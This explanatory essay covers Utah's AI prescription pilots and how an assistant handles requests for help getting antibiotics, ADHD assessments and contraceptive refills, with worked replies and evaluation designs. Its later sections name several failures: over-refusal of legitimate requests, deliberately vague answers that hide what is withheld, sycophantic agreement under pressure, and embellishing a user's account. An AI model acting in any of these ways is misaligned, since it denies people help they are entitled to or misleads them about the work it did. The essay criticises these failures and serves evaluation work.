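In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. The board argued that a refill is a medical decision because a clinician adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the medicine still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on a poor treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

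The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. This addresses the immediate safety concern but not the board's objection to automatic renewal, because the pilot's purpose is to reduce those reviews. The board's argument is strongest for medicines that need regular measurements. For example, a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't (Drug Topics, 2026).

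On the other hand, the board compares the AI with a careful doctor, and not every renewal gets a careful doctor's attention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's health record, and compared that requirement with the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The state has since listed better access to records among its improvements to the pilot. It also removed one drug from the pilot's list and arranged an independent evaluation.

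Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for any harm it causes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether an AI company has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello has also warned that once people accept such a system, its developer may be able to expand it with less scrutiny than it first faced.

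Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, would prefer a licensing system for AI, with common standards like those doctors must meet. A licence could require the kind of test that Peng and colleagues designed, but it would also need to check whether the system accepts false medical histories and whether it refuses patients who need treatment. Agreement rates from routine renewals can't show either, because most people renewing a long-term medicine have no reason to argue or lie.

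### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah moved beyond AI renewals in the autumn of 2026, when a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is open to adults in the state, covers only treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne. The AI can only choose from a set of pre-approved treatments.

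As with Doctronic, physician review decreases in stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed to a doctor. According to a company blog post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), Nolla can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement from physicians, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state.

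Acne is a sensible place to start, partly because a mistake is unlikely to be dangerous. The app also scans the face from five angles as well as asking questions, so lying would help a patient less than it would in an assessment for ADHD or sinus pain, where a camera shows very little.

The legal position is less secure. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The system may count as a medical device that needs FDA approval, and it is unclear whether federal law allows only licensed humans to prescribe. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

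More AI prescribers may follow. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

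## What should the assistant answer?

An assistant should help people tell a gatekeeper the truth as clearly and persuasively as possible, and refuse to invent or hide facts for them. It should also say when the medicine probably won't help, because an honest patient can still get a useless prescription. The assistant would tell the traveller in case A how likely the medicine is to help, as well as how to word the request, and would help the student in case B find real examples. It can give the women in cases C and D nearly everything they ask for, since neither needs to lie.

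### Three possible policies

The most cautious policy is to refuse all help with getting a prescription. An assistant can't examine anyone or check what they say, so refusing is the only way to be sure it never helps someone deceive a doctor. But under this policy, the assistant would dismiss the woman in case D, just as her clinicians do. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studies this kind of mistake, in which a model turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a prohibited one. Askell and colleagues tell Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, since it can keep people from information or resources they need.

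The opposite policy is to help with whatever the user asks. Adults have a strong claim to decide about their own bodies, gatekeepers are often wrong, and an assistant that tries to judge its users will misjudge some of them. In the worst case, the assistant would write a false medical history for a student who wants stimulants for exams, leaving out the student's heart condition, and the student could die.

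The assistant should fully help users make their true case, but refuse to fabricate anything. The main advantage of this policy is that the assistant doesn't have to work out who is honest, because an honest patient doesn't need invented symptoms. Lawyers follow a similar rule when they prepare witnesses.

This policy fails people whom the truth won't help. Under it, an assistant would have refused, perhaps wrongly, to help a transgender patient in the 1970s tell the childhood story that clinics expected. But an assistant hears only the user's side, so it would have to grant any exception for unjust requirements to everyone who claimed to face one. Most patients today also have some honest alternative, such as another clinic. The policy will harm the few who don't, which is a fair objection to it.

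A more common problem is that true statements, such as the traveller's flight date, can also lead to a bad prescription. Refusing to lie doesn't prevent this, so the assistant has to discuss the medicine as well as the wording.

### Four questions about a request

Four questions help an assistant apply this policy. Whom does the check protect? Is the wording the user wants true? How bad would a mistake be, and could anyone undo it? What lawful route would meet the user's need?

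| Case | Whom the check protects | Is the wording true? | If the decision is wrong | Lawful route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sinus pain | The traveller and strangers | Yes, if it keeps to the real pain and the trip | Side effects usually pass, but resistance is hard to reverse | Symptom relief, and a doctor if the illness lasts or worsens |
| B, ADHD assessment | The student and anyone who might get the pills | Unknown until the student describes the problem | Dependence or a missed illness, or years without treatment for real ADHD | A full assessment |
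| C, contraceptive refill | Mostly the woman herself | Yes, she hasn't asked for a lie | A blood clot, or an unwanted pregnancy | Pharmacist, online service or non-prescription pill |
| D, bladder infections | The woman and strangers | Yes, and she has test results | An unneeded course, or an infection that reaches the kidneys | Urine culture, treatment and a second opinion |

The assistant decides what to write based on whether the wording is true. It uses the other answers to decide what else it should mention and how firmly. The column on wrong decisions includes wrongful refusals, because an assistant that considers only wrongful approvals will be too cautious with the women in cases C and D.

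The assistant should ask when it lacks a fact that would change its advice. For the traveller, the most useful question is whether the pain has been getting better or worse. That question is about the illness, so it doesn't put an honest user under suspicion.

### The arithmetic for 1,000 travellers

Developers can put numbers on Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 senders by calculating a reply's average value per sender:

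V = sum over kinds of sender of share × (benefit − harm to the sender − harm to others)

Suppose 1,000 people send the traveller's message. One possible reply only helps them ask for an antibiotic, and all 1,000 get one. The other explains the odds, and all 1,000 wait. Waiting is the baseline, with a value of zero. The figures below are illustrative, and they measure everything in days of illness:

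- An antibiotic shortens a bacterial infection by three days and does nothing for a viral one.
- One person in eight has side effects that cost two days, which averages 0.25 days per person. The rate is realistic, since *Prevalence of Antibiotic Prescription in Patients with Acute Rhinosinusitis* gives 13%, but the two days are a guess.
- Each course costs other people about $10 through resistance. If a day of illness is worth $100, that is 0.10 days.

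The last number needed is the share of senders who have a bacterial infection. *Ambulatory antibiotic prescribing for acute sinusitis* cites estimates of 0.5% to 2%, while *Choosing Wisely Canada rhinology recommendations* gives 2% to 10%. At 2%, the value of helping everyone get an antibiotic is:

V = 0.02 × (3 − 0.25 − 0.10) + 0.98 × (0 − 0.25 − 0.10) = −0.29

With this reply, senders therefore lose an average of 0.29 days each, or 290 days in total. The table shows how the total changes with the share.

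| Senders with a bacterial infection | Days gained | Days lost to side effects | Days lost by other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | 60 | 250 | 100 | −290 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 100 | −50 |
| 117 in 1,000 | 351 | 250 | 100 | About 0 |
| 200 in 1,000 | 600 | 250 | 100 | +250 |

It is better to explain the odds and suggest waiting unless more than about 12% of the people asking have a bacterial infection, in which case the antibiotic does more good than harm.

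Doctors can use the same reasoning for a single patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above:

threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H)

B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Here B is 2.65 days and H is 0.35 days, which again gives a threshold of about 12%.

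If harm to other people weren't counted, the threshold would fall to 83 in 1,000. That harm therefore changes the answer only when the share is between about 8% and 12%. Below that range, the travellers as a group are better off waiting, even considering only their own interests. An assistant can usually make the case against the antibiotic without mentioning resistance.

Some travellers may care less about side effects than about their trip. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by letting patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight. A traveller who didn't mind side effects could count them as zero, but couldn't do the same with harm to strangers. That harm alone would keep the threshold at 33 in 1,000 (3.3%), still above 2%.

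### How far to trust the result

The weakest assumption is that an antibiotic saves three days. If it saved six days, the threshold would fall to about 6%, and if it saved a day and a half, it would rise to 23%. The cost of resistance matters less. Shrestha and colleagues put it at $1.10 to $27.40 for one American course, and across that range the threshold only moves between about 9% and 17%. The much higher estimate of $357 would make antibiotics a bad choice even if every traveller had a bacterial infection, which is another reason to doubt it.

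Trial results let us check this without knowing who has a bacterial infection. Cochrane found that antibiotics helped 5 to 11 more people in every 100 recover faster. If each of them gained three days, 1,000 travellers would gain 150 to 330 days in total and lose 350. Waiting is still better, though only slightly at the upper end.

The calculation also assumes that every traveller who asks gets an antibiotic. If doctors prescribed to a random half of them, the gains and losses would both halve and the threshold would stay the same. But doctors can sometimes tell bacterial infections from viral ones, so the table overstates the harm of a truthful request. A false account removes much of that benefit by making a viral illness look bacterial.

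On the other hand, the table undervalues waiting, because travellers who wait can still get treatment later. If those with a bacterial infection return to the doctor and get half the benefit of immediate treatment, the threshold rises to about 19%. Clear advice about when to return is therefore one of the most valuable parts of the reply.

A more basic limit of V is that it counts only the harms somebody remembers to include. It is easy to leave out a doctor's loss of trust or a false entry in a medical record, and a convenient lie can then appear to have a positive value. So the assistant should use the formula to choose between truthful replies, not to decide whether to write a false one.

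### Case A: sinus pain before a trip

A good reply to the traveller, who has had sinus pain for six days, might be:

> "Sinus pain at six days is usually viral, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Nearly half of people recover within a week without them. If 19 people like you took an antibiotic, about one would get better faster and two would have side effects, mostly stomach trouble. Painkillers, a saline rinse or a steroid nasal spray may help, and a pharmacist can tell you which are safe for you. A doctor should see you if you're no better by day ten, if you improve and then get worse, or if you have a high fever. Swelling around an eye, a stiff neck or confusion needs urgent care. At the appointment, it would help to say when the pain started, how it has changed and when you leave, and to ask what to do if it gets worse while you're away."

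The advice on timing follows AAO-HNS's *Adult Sinusitis* (2025), the American guideline for ear, nose and throat specialists. It tells clinicians to diagnose a bacterial infection if symptoms last at least ten days without improving, or improve and then get worse. Even then, clinicians should offer most patients the choice of waiting without antibiotics, as long as follow-up is available. Someone who writes on day twelve and is no better is more likely to have a bacterial infection than someone who writes earlier, and the assistant should tell them that it is time to see a doctor.

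Any safe reply has to include these criteria, even though a dishonest traveller could misuse them, because everyone else needs them to know when to return.

If the traveller says there is no time to be ill, the assistant can answer that the best evidence on time off work gives no sign that antibiotics get people back to work within days. *Antibiotic treatment for acute sinusitis and subsequent health care use* (Skow, Brænd and colleagues, 2026) followed 627,211 episodes of sinusitis in Norway. Patients who got antibiotics took about 25 more days of certified sick leave per 100 episodes in the first week than those who didn't, and about 11 fewer over the next four weeks. They were probably sicker to begin with, so antibiotics may not have caused the extra leave.

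If the traveller still wants to ask for an antibiotic, the assistant should help them word the request honestly. It should also mention antibiotic resistance at this point, in one sentence, because the traveller has already heard the personal reasons and only other people's interests remain. The assistant shouldn't start agreeing that the drug will work just because the traveller has asked three times.

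### Case B: an ADHD assessment

The assistant doesn't need to know whether the student has real difficulties before it replies:

> "You don't need special wording. The assessor needs to hear what actually happens to you. What made you book this? It would help to write down what happened on two or three recent occasions when it caused a problem, and how often it happens. Does it also happen outside your studies, and did it happen when you were younger? It's useful to include the times when you concentrate well, too. If you tell me in your own words, I'll help you put it in order, but I won't add anything. The assessor also needs to know about your sleep, mood, alcohol or drug use, other medicines and any heart problems, because these can affect the diagnosis or make a treatment unsafe. If it only happens around exams, they need to know that as well."

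The reply asks open questions instead of listing symptoms, so that the student's examples come from memory. It also asks for evidence against the diagnosis, which helps a student who wants an accurate answer.

Good examples are specific. An assessor learns very little from "I'm always distracted" but can ask about a missed rent payment or a form that sat unfinished for a month. If the student remembers only one such incident, the assistant should leave it at one. It shouldn't describe a typical incident and ask whether anything similar happened, because an anxious student could easily say yes even if it hadn't.

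The assistant can also help the student check the online clinic by suggesting they ask how long the assessment lasts, who does it, whether the assessor considers other explanations, and who will follow up.

### Case C: a contraceptive refill

The woman in Case C hasn't asked anyone to lie, so the assistant should give her every lawful route to a refill that it knows:

> "How many days of pills do you have left? You could ask the clinic today for a short supply to last until they can see you, and offer to send a blood pressure reading, which many pharmacies can take. You could ask the pharmacist too, because in some places they can supply the pill themselves or give you an emergency supply. An online contraceptive service may also be able to prescribe it. In the United States, you can buy Opill, an oestrogen-free pill, without a prescription. You need to take it within the same three hours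 every day, and a pharmacist can explain how to switch. Whoever supplies your pill needs to know if you smoke, get migraines, or have had high blood pressure or a blood clot. I'd suggest using condoms if you've already missed pills, and asking a pharmacist today about emergency contraception if you've had sex since then."

The number of pills she has left determines which route she should try first. With three weeks' supply, she can wait for the clinic to answer, but with two days' supply she should go to a pharmacy now. An assistant that only told her to contact her doctor would leave her with the problem she started with.

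In this reply, the assistant takes the purpose of the clinic's rule seriously but doesn't treat the visit as essential. A blood pressure reading and honest answers about migraine and smoking give most of the protection the visit was meant to provide.

### Case D: recurrent bladder infections

The woman in case D needs a firm request backed by her records, and the assistant can write it for her with gaps for the facts:

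> "I've had [number] bladder infections confirmed by urine culture since [date], and I've brought the results. My [symptoms] started on [day]. I'd like a urine culture today, before I take any antibiotic, and I'd like to talk about starting treatment while we wait for the result. If you don't think I need either, please explain why and put my request and your reasons in my notes."

She has to fill every gap from her own records or experience. If she isn't sure how many infections a culture confirmed, the assistant should suggest asking the clinic for the results before the visit. It should also tell her to get care the same day if she has a fever, pain in her side or back, or vomiting, or if she might be pregnant, because the infection could be in her kidneys or need faster treatment.

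A urine culture grows any bacteria in the sample and shows which antibiotics can kill them, so it can help her avoid taking a drug that no longer works. The assistant should warn her that the result may be negative this time, and suggest that if it is, she ask what else could be causing her symptoms and whether she should see a specialist.

Antibiotics for her would add to resistance in the same way as antibiotics for the traveller, but far more of the women who send her message will have a bacterial infection. If 60% of them do and the other illustrative figures stay the same, treatment gains 1.45 days per sender, compared with a loss of 0.29 days for the travellers. A general rule against helping people get antibiotics would treat these two groups alike.

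### The user admits to lying

When a user says outright that they don't have the symptoms, the assistant should decline to write them, briefly and without scolding. OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to shame a user for asking, but lets them mention possible consequences or suggest alternatives. One sentence is often enough: "I won't write symptoms you haven't had, but I can help you explain what's really going on."

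The assistant also has to be open about refusing. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to deliberately do poor work while implying that it is the best it can do. A weak version of a made-up medical history would still be false, and the user might rely on it.

Askell and colleagues also allow Claude to stay more wary for the rest of a conversation after someone reveals a harmful purpose. This is hard to apply if the student then says they do have some real problems. The student may be telling the truth, since people with real difficulties also exaggerate. The assistant can still ask what happened and organize the answer, as long as it uses only what the student says and suggests no symptoms.

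Others admit they have already lied. Someone may have denied a heart condition on a form last week and now be worried about the pills. The assistant should promptly tell them to contact the prescriber or a pharmacist before taking any more, and suggest a simple opening, such as "I left something out on the form and I need to correct it." It should avoid lecturing them, which could scare them out of calling.

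### The user says the doctor is biased

The user may be right, and the assistant usually can't tell, but the best help is the same either way. The user can bring records, describe what the problem prevents them from doing, ask why a request was refused, take someone along or see another clinician. If the pattern continues, the assistant can help write a complaint.

The assistant shouldn't defend the doctor by reflex. *Blind Refusal* examines whether models identify reasons why a rule might not deserve to be followed, including unfair application, and whether they engage with those reasons even when they decline to help. That is a good standard here. An assistant can say that doctors undertreat some groups and that exaggeration might work with this doctor, and still explain why it won't write the exaggeration.

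### The user asks only for the diagnostic criteria

The assistant should provide diagnostic criteria when users ask for them. The criteria are public, patients have good reasons to read them, and in the 2017 experiment, information about symptoms made no significant difference to how well students faked ADHD. The assistant should add that meeting a list of criteria isn't enough for a diagnosis, because the clinician also has to rule out other causes.

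An assistant can say that assessors check for faking, and that people who answer honestly should simply do their best, without explaining how the checks work or how to get past them. Such an explanation would help dishonest patients much more than honest ones.

A user can also seek a false history in small steps, asking for the criteria, then for the answers that assessors find convincing, then for a childhood to match. Askell and colleagues point out that thinking of replies as policies helps with requests split into harmless-looking parts. The assistant should judge each message in light of the earlier ones. Here, it can answer the question about criteria normally but should stop when the user asks it to supply answers or memories.

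### How replies go wrong

Lecturing is the easiest failure to recognise. It also wastes the assistant's one chance to tell the traveller something useful, because many people will stop reading before they reach the advice on painkillers.

Suspicion does more damage to patients like the woman in case D. An assistant might see the words "antibiotic" and "make them listen" and warn her about manipulating doctors. Then both her clinicians and the assistant she asked for help would have disbelieved her.

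Vague answers are harder to spot than open refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has a category for replies that look cooperative but are deliberately unclear or incomplete, with no indication that anything has been withheld. A patient who gets such a reply may go to the appointment thinking they are prepared, instead of looking for help elsewhere as they could after an open refusal.

An assistant should not polish a story that the user has admitted is false, and it should also avoid adding falsehoods to an honest one. If a student writes that they sometimes lose their keys, and the assistant's draft says that they constantly lose important items, the assistant has exaggerated without being asked. The student may not notice, or may assume that this is how people talk to assessors. The assistant should therefore include only facts the user gave, without overstating or understating them.

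### Testing with paired prompts

A test that only counts refusals can't distinguish a careful assistant from a useless one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues for measuring harmful compliance together with over-refusal, which is declining or hedging a request the assistant should have helped with. XSTest, described in *PsychoSafe* (2026), is one established way to do this. It contains 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts built on the same templates.

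*PsychoSafe* shows why both halves are necessary. After further training, one model complied with almost no harmful requests, which could have meant that it was refusing everything. But it refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so it was distinguishing safe prompts from harmful ones.

The same method would work for medical gatekeepers. Each pair of prompts should differ in one detail, and only some of those details should change the answer.

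| What differs between the two prompts | What a good assistant does | Failure the pair reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The student describes real difficulties, or reports none and asks for some | Helps with the real ones and declines to invent any | Refusing both, or writing a false history |
| The traveller has been ill for six days, or for twelve without improving | Gives different advice about seeing a doctor | Reciting a stock answer against antibiotics |
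| The user's heart condition appears in the draft, or the user asks to remove it | Edits the first draft and declines to hide the condition | Polishing a false account |
| The woman in case D names the antibiotic that worked before, or doesn't | Helps equally in both | Suspicion of informed patients |
| The patient is a man or a woman, Black or white | Helps equally in both | Bias |
| The user asks neutrally, or insists that antibiotics always work | Gives the same facts | Sycophancy |

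An assistant should pass a pair of prompts only if it handles both well. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each with one honest request and one that asks for a lie. An assistant that refuses everything, or one that agrees to everything, would get half of the 200 prompts right but pass none of the pairs.

Graders also need more than two categories. Peng and colleagues separated good refusals, which address the patient's concern and offer an alternative or explain when to seek help, from dismissive refusals and from replies that avoid the question. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reserves its top score for models that neither give in nor become unhelpfully rigid, and that respectfully explain the clinical reason for disagreeing. For drafts, graders should also count the facts that don't appear in the user's account, which would catch exaggeration that a general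 impression of quality would miss.

The test conversations have to continue past the first reply, because most failures in earlier tests came after it. The user in the test should raise practical objections as well as repeat the request. Testers should run each prompt several times, since a model can answer well once and badly the next time.

The test needs to cover many different illnesses and types of question. Ping and colleagues found that models accepted false claims in 16.6% of trials about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with between 1.8% and 5.5% in other categories. The traveller's case depends on how often sinus infections are bacterial, which is a question about epidemiology. An assistant could pass a test made up mostly of questions about drug doses and still give in when the traveller insisted that most sinus infections are bacterial.
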